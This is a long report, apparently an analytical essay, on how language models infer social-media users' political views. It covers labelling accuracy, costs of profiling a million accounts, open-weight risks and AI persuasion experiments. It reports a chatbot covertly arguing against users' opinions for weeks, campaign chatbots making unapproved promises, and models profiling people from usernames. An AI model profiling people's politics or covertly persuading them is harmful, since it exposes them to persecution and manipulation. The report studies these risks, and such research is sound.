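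The table compares the two sets of 2020 vote labels for 3,537 users. It omits the rows for the smaller parties, to which the workers assigned 17 users and GPT-3.5 assigned 28.

| 2020 vote | Workers' total | GPT-3.5's total | Users with this label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2,197 | 2,134 | 1,906 |
| Republican | 969 | 1,009 | 864 |
| Would not vote | 354 | 366 | 71 |

The workers' and the model's totals are close in every row. When both chose a major party, they chose the same one 97% of the time, which is unsurprising for people tweeting about Trump and Biden. But they agreed on only 71 of the people who would stay at home, so their lists of non-voters would be very different, even though either total could be used to estimate how many users would not vote. Cerina and Duch did not know how these users actually voted, so nobody can say which list was better.

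People who tweet about candidates are not a fair sample of voters, so adding up their labels would give a poor forecast. Cerina and Duch instead fitted a model that predicted a person's vote from their state and personal traits. They applied it to 117,844 types of American, such as Black men aged 55 to 64 in Alabama with a given income, education and past vote. Then they weighted each type's predicted vote by the type's estimated size and added up the results for each state. This technique is called multilevel regression and post-stratification. They also used national averages from ordinary polls to correct for the parties' unequal presence on Twitter.

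The method's typical error for the gap between the parties in a state was 6 percentage points, compared with 5 for the polling site FiveThirtyEight. The labels account for only part of this accuracy, because the statistical model also used how each state had voted before. Shifting every state's 2016 result by the true national swing gave an error of only 3 points, though nobody knew that swing until after the election. Predicting which states would depart from the national swing is a harder test. The method explained 22% of that variation in the Democratic vote, compared with 62% for FiveThirtyEight.

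GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have included the result of the 2020 election. Cerina and Duch doubt that this affected labels for individual users, but they tested the approach again before the 2024 election. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, October 2024) reported estimates "broadly exchangeable" with those of other pollsters. Agreement with other polls is a weaker test than agreement with an election result, but this time the training data could not have included the outcome.

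A larger sample does not correct errors that all run in one direction. Cerina and Duch calculated that replacing a human labeller with GPT-3.5 would put 590 more people out of every 1,000 in the top income bracket, whatever the sample size. They also tried a sample of 30,154 users, with only five tweets from each for the model to label. The typical error in a state rose from 6 points to 10, though the sample was almost seven times larger, and they attribute this mainly to worse labels. Profiling people who post little is therefore a problem even for pollsters who only need group estimates.

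### Whether a model's own politics skew its labels

Language models tend to give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat and placed each model on the left–right axis of the German parliament. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were on average 9% of the way from the centre to the left end, and the largest models were 22% of the way.

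A model's answers can also change with the language of the question. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models' answers in English, Spanish and French. All five scored left of centre (below zero) on economics in all three languages, but GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French.

These studies measure models' opinions, which need not affect how the models classify users, just as a left-wing journalist may be excellent at recognising conservatives. A skewed classifier would misclassify one party's supporters more often than the other's, and researchers can detect that only by comparing the errors for each party.

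A rough check using Cerina and Duch's labels gives little sign that a model's left-leaning answers lead to left-leaning labels. Among users whom GPT-3.5 assigned to a major party, it labelled as Democrats 4% of those the workers had called Republican, and as Republicans 3% of those the workers had called Democrats. The difference is small, and the workers may have made mistakes too. This is also only one comparison, with an old hosted model and unusually political users.

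The evidence that names affect a model's judgement is stronger. Yeste and colleagues showed their simulated Spanish voters the same posts with and without a party leader's name attached. Adding the name of the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered average support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support). Adding the name of Santiago Abascal, of the radical-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19. Real voters also react to names, so a model imitating them may be right to do the same.

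But Yeste and colleagues also cite studies without role-play. In one, a party cue changed the sentiment that models assigned to the same statement. In another, a very large audit, models treated right-wing politicians less favourably than left-wing ones when only the name differed. If a model classifies a neutral remark about Abascal as hostile, it could place the writer too far to the left. None of these experiments measured how often that happens when a model labels authors.

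Stereotypes could distort labels even if a model had no partisan bias. Cerina and Duch worried that once GPT-3.5 had described a user as highly educated, it would be more likely to add "Democrat" regardless of what was in the tweets, so they randomised the order of the questions to prevent a consistent bias. The model did overestimate education, putting many users in the college group whom the workers had not. If it also inferred party from education, it would be most likely to mislabel Democrats without degrees and Republicans with them. Randomising the order spreads such errors around but does not correct any one person's label.

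### How much accuracy each use requires

Pollsters care less about how many labels are wrong than about whether the errors balance, while campaigns care about who the wrongly labelled people are. If a reminder to vote works equally well on everyone, each opponent who receives it cancels out one supporter, while people who favour neither party make little difference to the result. In the example where 40% of people are unaligned, fewer than half of the people labelled Democrats are Democrats, but they outnumber the Republicans on that list by four to one, so a Democratic campaign that reminded everyone on it would still gain votes on balance. An appeal for donations could pay off at a much lower precision, because most of the wrong recipients will ignore it.

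A classifier can help officials search for a small group even if only 7.5% of the accounts it flags belong to members. To find 16,000 members, officials would have to read 800,000 accounts chosen at random, but only 212,000 if they started with the flagged ones, which is almost three quarters less reading. If they accuse everyone flagged without reading the accounts, they will wrongly accuse 196,000 people.

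A harasser needs only a target and a label that others will believe, so people can face the same threats or lose their jobs whether the label is right or wrong. Some governments have also punished people for opinions they did not hold. Someone mislabelled by a model because of posts about church and trucks may never learn of the label, and if they do, they may find it hard to answer because they have no political statement to explain or retract.

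## What it costs to profile a million accounts, and what open weights change

Someone who wants to profile a million accounts has to obtain their posts, run a model over them and check the labels. In late 2026, running a small model costs a few hundred dollars. The posts can cost half a million dollars or almost nothing, depending on the platform. Careful checking can cost as much as the posts.

### Where the posts come from

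Outside programs usually get posts through an application programming interface (API), a platform's official channel for developers. Researchers could once download tweets in bulk this way for free. Paywalls, truncated feeds and closed channels followed, in a period that *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) calls the "post-API era".

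Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would start charging for access to its data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would still get data free (Fortune, 2023), but in August 2024 House Science Committee Democrats (2024) were still pressing the company about researchers' access. Reddit now has to approve a developer or research account first. After that, collecting public content is fairly simple, according to *Reddit*, an assessment by NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian university laboratory. Lee and colleagues gathered their Reddit comments well after the 2023 restrictions.

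X, formerly Twitter, used to sell API access at flat rates of $200 or $5,000 a month. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) describes the switch to charging per item. X lists a post at $0.005 and a user profile at $0.010, so 100 posts from each of a million accounts would cost $500,000, and the profiles another $10,000. X also caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month, so collecting the posts would take almost three years. Bigger customers negotiate an Enterprise contract, for which X advertises custom or unlimited volumes.

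X's rules say that developers, including paying customers, must never "derive or infer" a user's political affiliation or beliefs, and separately ban surveillance and individual profiling. Developers may analyse posts in aggregate if they store no personal data, which would allow them to estimate how many users favour each party but not to list those users. X can cut off customers it catches breaking these rules, but it cannot see what software they use to analyse the posts after it has delivered them.

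Commercial resellers also sell posts from X. TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026), a post on a data vendor's blog, estimates that their prices are a fraction of X's official price for most customers who mainly read posts, though the vendor is an interested party. American courts have not settled how far companies may copy such data without permission. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's suit over the copying of its search results but left Google free to refile (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*). A week later, MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported that Reddit's suit over posts taken from Google's search results could go ahead.

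Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, is designed so that anyone can query the servers that hold its users' posts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) points out that this lets anyone read everything a known user has posted. The live stream of posts, likes and follows requires no login, according to *Streaming data*, a page in the documentation for AT Protocol, the technology underneath Bluesky. In August 2026 Bluesky added downloads from an archive of the whole network (Bluesky, 2026). These require an access token, which the company introduced to keep the service reliable and cheap to run.

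Researchers already work with large amounts of this material. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a team recorded 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, more than ten times the 100 million in the example above. Ready-made datasets also exist. *PolitiSky24* (2025) contains all the Bluesky posts and reposts of 8,561 users who frequently posted about American politics, nearly 18.5 million items, with labels for the users' stances. *Finding Common Ground* (2026) uses an openly licensed dataset with one file of public actions for each active user. The part it uses includes 846 million follow relationships among 2 million accounts.

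A hundred million posts therefore cost $500,000 from X and close to nothing from Bluesky, though the lower price doesn't help a profiler whose targets post only on X.

### Profiling from a username alone

Someone using a hosted model that can browse the web might not need to collect posts themselves. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this by giving models usernames from X and asking for each account holder's age, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation.

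The team began with 48 invented accounts, one for every combination of four age groups, two genders, two political orientations and three levels of socioeconomic status. GPT-4o wrote 30 tweets for each account, and research assistants posted them over 15 days. X suspended 21 of the accounts, which left 27 for the analysis. The team tried GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Llama-3-8B-Web, an open-weight model with web browsing, and none refused.

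This part of the study is weak evidence of how well models read posts. The models classified politics about as accurately for suspended accounts, which showed only a name and a picture, as for live ones, so they may have been guessing from names and faces. In the researchers' pilot, most models needed 24 to 48 hours to find new posts, but the researchers kept the accounts private until the last 24 hours. Llama did not classify any conservative account correctly.

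The second sample is better. It consists of 1,384 people from several countries who had shared their Twitter usernames and described their politics in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o and o3 were asked to classify them as strongly liberal, strongly conservative or moderate, with "moderate" covering everyone in between. GPT-4o was right more than half the time and o3 less than half. The models inferred politics less accurately than any other trait, and GPT-4o did significantly worse on conservatives than on the other two groups.

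Alizadeh and colleagues treat accuracy above 50% as substantially better than chance, since a random guess among three options is right a third of the time. But if most participants fell into the broad middle group, which seems likely, a program that always answered "moderate" would also have scored above 50%.

Searching the web for each account is cheap. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed web searches at $10 per thousand, so one search for each of a million accounts would cost $10,000, plus a charge for the text the model reads. Buying the posts from X would cost fifty times as much. But a search can only return what the search engine has indexed, and it may have indexed nothing for an obscure account.

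### The computing bill

Providers charge for text by the token, a fragment that averages about three quarters of an English word. The cost of having a model read the posts is

cost = accounts × tokens per account × price per token.

If each account has 100 posts of 40 tokens, a million accounts come to 4 billion tokens. The host GroqCloud charged $0.05 per million input tokens on 10 November 2026 for Llama-3.1-8B, the open-weight model that Lee and colleagues tested, according to LLM Reference's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GroqCloud*. At that price, reading all the posts would cost $200. Another host, DeepInfra, charged $0.02 in June, according to LLM Reference's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on DeepInfra*, and at that price the same job would cost $80.

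Small hosted models cost about the same. In September, OpenAI charged $0.20 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.05 for the older GPT-5 nano. In October, the price-comparison site CostBench listed the newer GPT-6 Luna at $0.10. The best models cost much more; for example, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8.

| Model and date of price | Per million input tokens | 4 billion tokens |
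|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on DeepInfra, June 2026 | $0.02 | $80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GroqCloud, November 2026 | $0.05 | $200 |
| GPT-5 nano, September 2026 | $0.05 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | $0.10 | $400 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, September 2026 | $0.20 | $800 |
| GPT-4o, September 2026 | $2.50 | $10,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | $8.00 | $32,000 |

These figures leave out the instructions and the model's output, which add to the cost but still leave computing cheap. If Llama reads an account's 100 posts together and returns one label, 100 tokens of instructions and a 10-token answer add about $6 for the million accounts at GroqCloud's prices. If it labels every post separately, as some voting methods require, it reads the instructions 100 million times, and the total rises from about $206 to $780. Models that reason in writing before they answer cost more. At GPT-5.6 Luna's output price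 of $1.20 per million tokens, 500 tokens of reasoning per account would add $600.

The $200 pays for running an open-weight model on somebody else's machines, where the operator may be able to see the requests. For private hardware, SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per dollar* puts the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, on Nvidia's B200 chip at $0.013 per million tokens. At that rate, 4 billion tokens cost $52, or about 30 hours of one chip's time. The estimate assumes that the chip costs $1.73 an hour, as it would for a very large owner, and a small organisation would pay more. For someone with an ordinary computer, the main constraint would be time. A machine that read 2,000 tokens a second would take 23 days.

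People are far slower than language models. An account's 4,000 tokens are about 3,000 words, which take 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading a million accounts would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 full-time readers, and would cost $3 million at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. Cutting the reading to ten posts per account would still cost $300,000, and the readers would have less text to judge from.

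Compared with the classifiers of 2013, a language model saves the cost of labelled training data. It saves nothing on computing, because adding up word counts or Likes for a million accounts costs next to nothing on a laptop.

### Matching and checking

At official prices, a profiler who used Llama on GroqCloud to label a million X accounts would spend $510,000 on data and about $200 on the model. The result would be a list of labelled accounts, but most uses require knowing who owns them. The openly licensed Bluesky dataset, for example, identifies its users by a permanent code. An American campaign would have to match accounts to the voter file, and a harasser might have to find out who is behind a pseudonym.

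X restricts this step too. Without a user's express consent, developers may link an account to a person only by using public data or information the user gave them directly, and only if the link would not surprise the user. Matches also go out of date. Of the 1,901 valid usernames from the 2018 survey, only 1,384 (73%) still led to an active account when Alizadeh and colleagues returned to them.

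To learn the model's average error rate, a profiler still needs accounts whose owners' politics are known. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the profiler could estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points, but would have to persuade those people to state their politics truthfully.

Someone has to read a person's posts to check whether the model is right about them. In the earlier example of a group that makes up 2% of a million accounts, a classifier that was right 80% of the time flagged 212,000 accounts. Reading those at 12 minutes each would take 42,400 hours and cost $636,000 at the same assumed wage, more than 3,000 times the cost of running Llama. A profiler who does not care about false accusations can skip this work, and a few hundred dollars then covers most of the cost once they have the posts.

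### What open weights add

GPT-5 nano costs the same per token as Llama on GroqCloud, so a profiler has little reason to choose an open-weight model for its price. The argument that open weights add risk is instead about secrecy and control.

When an operator runs a downloaded model, no provider can close their account, and no outside log exists for a court to demand or an investigator to search. The posts and labels also stay on the operator's own computers. A security service, or a party that a leak would embarrass, may value this secrecy more than a few points of accuracy.

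Downloaded models also can't be withdrawn. OpenAI is winding down the service that let customers fine-tune its models on their own examples. New customers can no longer use it, and existing customers' fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. No company could retire a party classifier that someone had built from a downloaded copy of Llama. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that providers restrict profiling by username in public products and reserve it for verified research. A provider can restrict a hosted model overnight, but the developer of an open-weight model can only change future releases.

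The value of the secrecy depends on how the profiler got the posts. A customer who orders 100 million posts from X has already drawn attention to itself, whichever model it uses to label them. Someone who saves Bluesky's live stream and labels it on a private machine may never identify themselves to anyone. The same is true of an organisation that already holds the posts, such as a data broker or a police force.

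The added risk of open weights is probably modest, however. A provider's logs and bans prevent profiling only if the provider notices it and objects. OpenAI's models did not refuse any requests in Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, and Cerina and Duch used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label thousands of users for an opinion poll. A request to label posts by party looks much the same whether it comes from a pollster or from someone who plans to persecute the users. Profiling a million accounts costs $800 at GPT-5.6 Luna's price, so the size of the order may not alert the provider either.

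Hosted models may have added more risk than open-weight ones where browsing is concerned. Apart from Llama-3-8B-Web, the open-weight models that Alizadeh and colleagues considered in 2025 could not retrieve posts from X. This difference is unlikely to last, since people can connect a downloaded model to a browser themselves.

Older classifiers further weaken the case that open weights add to the risk. A logistic regression also runs offline, leaves no log with a provider and can't be recalled, and in Lee and colleagues' study the best of the trained classifiers beat Llama on single Reddit texts. Open-weight models do add to the risk, though, because they are the first tools that need neither the labelled examples used to train a classifier nor the provider that runs a hosted model.

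The availability of open-weight models will make little practical difference to many profilers. Labelling a million X accounts costs about $510,200 with Llama, which has open weights, and would cost about $510,800 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which does not. X's prices and rules are a far bigger obstacle to someone labelling accounts at these prices than any decision about model weights. Open weights matter most to someone who already has the posts, has no labelled examples and has good reason to hide. A government agency looking for critics in a country without party registration could meet all three conditions.

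Nobody can measure how often people use open-weight models on their own machines to profile social-media users politically. A provider can publish the number of accounts it has banned for profiling, but there is no such record for models run privately. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

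## Campaigns: from a label to a targeted message

Knowing that an account probably belongs to a Democrat helps a campaign only if it can contact the owner. The campaign has to turn such labels into a list of people it can reach, choose a message for each of them, deliver it and find out whether it worked. American campaigns have done this for more than twenty years, mostly with better data than a language model could infer from posts.

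### What American campaigns already hold

Before 2004, campaigns planned by precinct, the small area that votes at one polling place. In *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026), Sara Fagen, who worked on George W. Bush's 2004 re-election campaign, recalls that it used an algorithm to predict who would support Bush and who needed persuading, wherever they lived. Barack Obama's campaign built such predictions into its structure in 2008.

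Campaigns start with the voter file, a state's list of its registered voters. According to Point Blank Political, a campaign vendor, the file gives people's addresses and ages and the elections they voted in. It can't show whom they voted for, because the ballot is secret. About thirty states also record a party for each voter. Texas and Georgia do not, but they record which party's primary a person voted in, which is nearly as useful. Wisconsin records neither a voter's party nor which party's primary they voted in.

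Data companies fill many of the gaps. L2, which sells to both parties, adds information from credit bureaus and telephone companies, according to Codamail's *Political Data & Voter Analytics*. TargetSmart, which works for Democrats, advertises records on 208 million voters and 53 million unregistered adults, with 171 million mobile numbers. Such firms also sell estimates of how likely a person is to support a party or to vote. *How Data and Artificial Intelligence are Actually Transforming American Elections* (Juneja and McBride, 2023) describes how campaigns combine the purchased data with their own records and their party's.

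| What a campaign needs | Voter file with commercial data | Label inferred from posts |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Recorded in about thirty states, estimated elsewhere | Estimated, and unreliable for people who avoid politics |
| Past turnout | Recorded | Unknown |
| A way to make contact | Address, often a phone number | The account only |
| Issues the person cares about | Estimated, if at all | Sometimes stated outright |
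| Coverage | Nearly every registered voter | People who post in public |

### From an account to a delivered message

Matching accounts to people adds errors to those already in the labels. Suppose a model labels 80% of accounts correctly and 90% of the matches are right. If a wrongly matched person fits the label half the time by chance, 77% of the people on the contact list will be labeled with the right party. Accounts without a real name mostly drop out of the list, and so do people with common names in large cities.

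The campaign then decides what to send each person on the list. It might ask reliable supporters for money, remind occasional voters to vote, send arguments to the undecided and ignore opponents. It can use voting records to distinguish supporters who always vote from those who often stay at home, which party labels don't show. Language models help more with writing the messages, since they can produce a separate version for each group or even each person. Fagen expects campaigns eventually to send 20 million people "20 million different campaigns" at the press of a button, though probably not by 2028.

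A campaign rarely needs to know a person's social-media account to send them a targeted message. It can upload names, phone numbers or email addresses, and the advertising platform finds the matching users. In *Capturing the Power of Voter Data*, Simpli.fi offers advertisers L2's voter records for this kind of targeting. Platforms also sell access to groups they have defined themselves, and German parties used such groups on Facebook in 2021.

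To measure the result, a careful campaign picks part of its list at random, leaves those people alone and compares the two groups afterwards. For turnout it can check the voter file. For votes it has to run a survey, and small effects require very large ones. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where *p* is the share who would do the thing anyway and *d* is the smallest change worth detecting. If half the voters already support a candidate and a message wins over one more in every hundred, *n* is about 40,000. A candidate for a state legislature will never survey that many people, and so has to take a vendor's word for whether the message worked.

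### Where a label from posts would add most

Point Blank Political points out that the voter file does not show what people care about. An American campaign can usually look up a voter's party, so a post complaining about a closed hospital could be more useful to it than a guess at the writer's party.

Party labels are more useful in countries without party registration, but campaigns there have found other ways to locate supporters. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* cites a Dutch foundation, hired by more than 70 political parties, that combined polls with municipal data to find the areas where each party's supporters lived. A language model applied to social-media posts could identify individual supporters instead of neighbourhoods, but only among people who post.

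Small campaigns are also likely to benefit because they cannot afford analysts, although they too can buy voter data. Digiday describes a first-time candidate in Kentucky whose consultants combined a poll, voter records and data on Meta's users to plan a $20,000 advertising campaign. The consultants used AI to produce the advertisements faster and more cheaply. For a campaign of that size, a model that writes well is probably more useful than one that guesses people's party affiliation.

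### What Cambridge Analytica took

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, told clients that it could target voters by personality as well as party. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, supplied its Facebook data. In 2014 he offered a personality quiz through a Facebook app, which about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect data on their friends too, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Kogan's company turned Likes into personality scores, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done, and matched the scores to American voter records.

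There is strong evidence that the company took this data improperly. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users by telling them that the app would not collect identifying information, when it was recording their Facebook user IDs. The FTC also fined Facebook $5 billion that year for a wider set of privacy failures. Britain's Information Commissioner had already fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed.

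The evidence that the profiles worked is weak. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, searched the company's servers and emails and told Parliament in October 2020 that it had relied mostly on widely available techniques. She also concluded that it had probably exaggerated its claim to hold 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. Some of the company's own staff doubted that its predictions were accurate.

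Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica changed the result of an election, or even how many votes it affected. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign hired the company, but campaign officials said afterwards that they had used the Republican Party's voter data instead of the company's personality scores. They had an obvious motive to play down the connection, though no regulator has shown that the campaign used the scores. Brad Parscale, who ran that campaign's digital operation, later founded Campaign Nucleus. Fortune (2024) reports that Campaign Nucleus was offering to use AI to find persuadable voters.

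### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Later experiments have tested the central claim directly by randomly assigning people to tailored or untailored messages. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, first tested a set of advertisements on Americans, then used machine learning to predict which one would work best on whom. When every advertisement concerned the same policy, targeting outperformed the alternatives by 70% or more on average. Using more than one trait to choose the advertisement brought no further gain.

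The advantage of targeting also depended on the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, observe that in the 2023 experiment even randomly chosen messages moved opinion on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. Only targeted messages clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

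Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested messages written for each person rather than chosen from a finished set. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), they asked 8,587 people for demographic and political details, which GPT-4 used to write each person a message on one of four issues. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. When Teeny and Matz warned against overinterpreting this result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage for tailoring.

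A later experiment did find a gain from personalisation, but it was small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons for it. In other versions, the researchers used this information and nine further details, including party, to train the models or to select the most promising reply. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

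| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of at least twelve replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

No form of personalisation added more than one point. These models also had far better information than a campaign could infer from posts, since participants had stated their opinions and explained them. If a correct party label added the full 0.43 points and a wrong one subtracted the same amount, labels that were right 80% of the time would add about 0.26 points on average. By the rule of thumb above, detecting even the full 0.43-point effect on an evenly divided vote would take about 216,000 people in each group.

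In this experiment, selecting the best of several replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, the small open-weight model that Lee and colleagues used for profiling, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a downloaded model can therefore gain more by improving the model's arguments than by profiling the audience. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so voters would get less accurate information.

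Other experiments have had mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when given demographic details about its opponent.

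Tailoring to personality has produced more consistent results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, by Simchon and colleagues (2024), reports four studies in which people found political advertisements somewhat more persuasive when the style matched their personality. Simchon and colleagues estimate that a typical improvement in the match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. They count someone as persuaded if their rating of an advertisement rises past the middle of a five-point scale, but people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their mind or their vote. Warnings may not help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), reports three studies in which matched advertisements remained more persuasive despite pop-up warnings.

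Researchers in all these experiments paid or recruited people to give their attention, which a campaign cannot do. Velez and colleagues measured how much this matters. They built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. Of 4.97 million people invited by email, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the person's own view of UBI whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

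Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted opinion on universal basic income (UBI) by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500, though the first is too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot had information on each person's starting position but few chances to use it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the eight-week group never had one that mentioned UBI.

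Campaigns that text voters also get few conversations. In a 2026 race in Wisconsin, messages to over a million voters led to more than 10,000 conversations, according to a vendor's figures reported in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an 8.34-point shift in opinion from a model with a basic instruction to persuade. If each conversation had that effect and the shift carried over fully into votes, 10,000 conversations would yield 834 votes. Personalisation would add 43. Both numbers are overestimates, because a shift in agreement does not always change a vote and only about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

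### Harms that do not depend on persuasion

A campaign can use labels to discourage people from voting without changing their opinions. In September 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News reported that it had obtained the database of Trump's 2016 campaign, with records on almost 200 million Americans. In 16 closely fought states, an algorithm had sorted voters into eight groups, including one called "Deterrence". The campaign's chief data scientist had publicly described this group as people the campaign hoped would not vote. It included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people were 32% of the population and 61% of the group.

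The list is good evidence that the campaign sorted people this way. There is also evidence of intent. Shortly before the election, a senior official told Bloomberg that the campaign had "three major voter suppression operations under way", one aimed at African Americans. It is much harder to establish what the people on the list saw, because Facebook kept no public archive of political advertisements in 2016. Parscale denied that the campaign had targeted Black voters.

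Nobody has shown how many people stayed home because of it. Black turnout fell from about 67% in 2012 to 60% in 2016, but Obama was no longer on the ballot, and several states had changed their voting rules. More general evidence makes an effect plausible. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, published in January 2026, argues that studies of social-media campaigns often find no effect because they average over everyone. It cites a large field experiment in which the average effect was zero but some groups responded. A message aimed at discouraging one group could therefore lower that group's turnout without a detectable effect on the average.

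Targeting also makes it easier to promise different things to different people. A candidate who tells farmers that a water project will go ahead and tells conservationists that it won't risks being caught if both promises appear on television. In private messages, neither group sees what the other was told, so such contradictions are hard to document. A chatbot might also make these promises without anyone in the campaign approving them. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) identifies this as a risk of campaigns' increasing use of chatbots.

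Other people receive no message. Campaigns save money by skipping opponents and people who rarely vote, so a wrong label can make them skip a supporter. The classifier in the earlier example would mislabel 60,000 of 300,000 Democrats as Republicans, and a Democratic campaign that relied on it would not ask those people for their vote or remind them when to vote. Voter files carry a similar risk, because campaigns may skip people who have never voted, and those people may never start if nobody contacts them.

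Labelling a person's politics also reduces their privacy, even if no one acts on the label. Privacy International's *Technology, data and elections* warns that profiling can discourage people from taking part in politics. This harm is hard to measure because people who stop posting about politics rarely say why. Leaks are easier to prove, and Channel 4's reporters could expose the "Deterrence" list only because they had obtained a campaign's private records on most of the American electorate.

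### Language models in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI heavily in 2026, mostly for office work. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, found that 57% used it daily, up from 34% a year earlier. Respondents found it most valuable for drafting internal documents, summarising research and brainstorming. Sorting voters was not among the eight uses reported.

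A smaller survey, run in May 2026 by several partners and Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, did ask about targeting. Of the 68 campaign professionals who volunteered to take part, 22% used AI for voter targeting and 23% used it to analyse voter data, or about 15 people in each case. "Targeting" could mean anything from choosing postcodes for an advertisement to labelling individuals. Katie Harbath, one of the organisers, told Campaigns & Elections that campaigns were mainly using AI behind the scenes (*A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*).

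Some of the tools read social media for purposes that don't require labeling any real person. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes EyesOver, which Republicans use to follow trends in public sentiment across millions of sites. A Republican strategist called it "crazy accurate", but this is a customer's opinion, not a test result. Another tool, Aaru, simulates groups of voters that a campaign can poll, which doesn't require labeling real people either.

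Texting bots come closest to political profiling. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that they hold thousands of conversations at once, record what each voter wants and use the answers to shape later messages. A person usually writes the first text, and the bot takes over if the voter replies. The campaign gets a record of political opinions attached to a phone number, without inferring anything from posts or matching an account to a name. Vendors say that 5% to 10% of people respond. Voters who answer have chosen to discuss politics, though they may not realise that the campaign is profiling them.

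The bots have spread beyond well-funded races. In October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described how Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning a House seat in West Virginia, used them. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, the candidate whose supporters hired the texting company Convos won by a large margin. Only a comparison with similar voters who received no texts could show whether the texts helped, so the win is not evidence that they did.

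Sellers of voter data make larger claims. Resonate advertises that it alone accurately predicted the last three presidential elections and that its AI helps campaigns reach voters "individually and at scale". But a forecast can be accurate even when many of the individual labels behind it are wrong. *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26* (2026), a vendor's sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, promotes AI personalisation as a replacement for sorting voters into groups, but personalisation made little difference in the experiments above.

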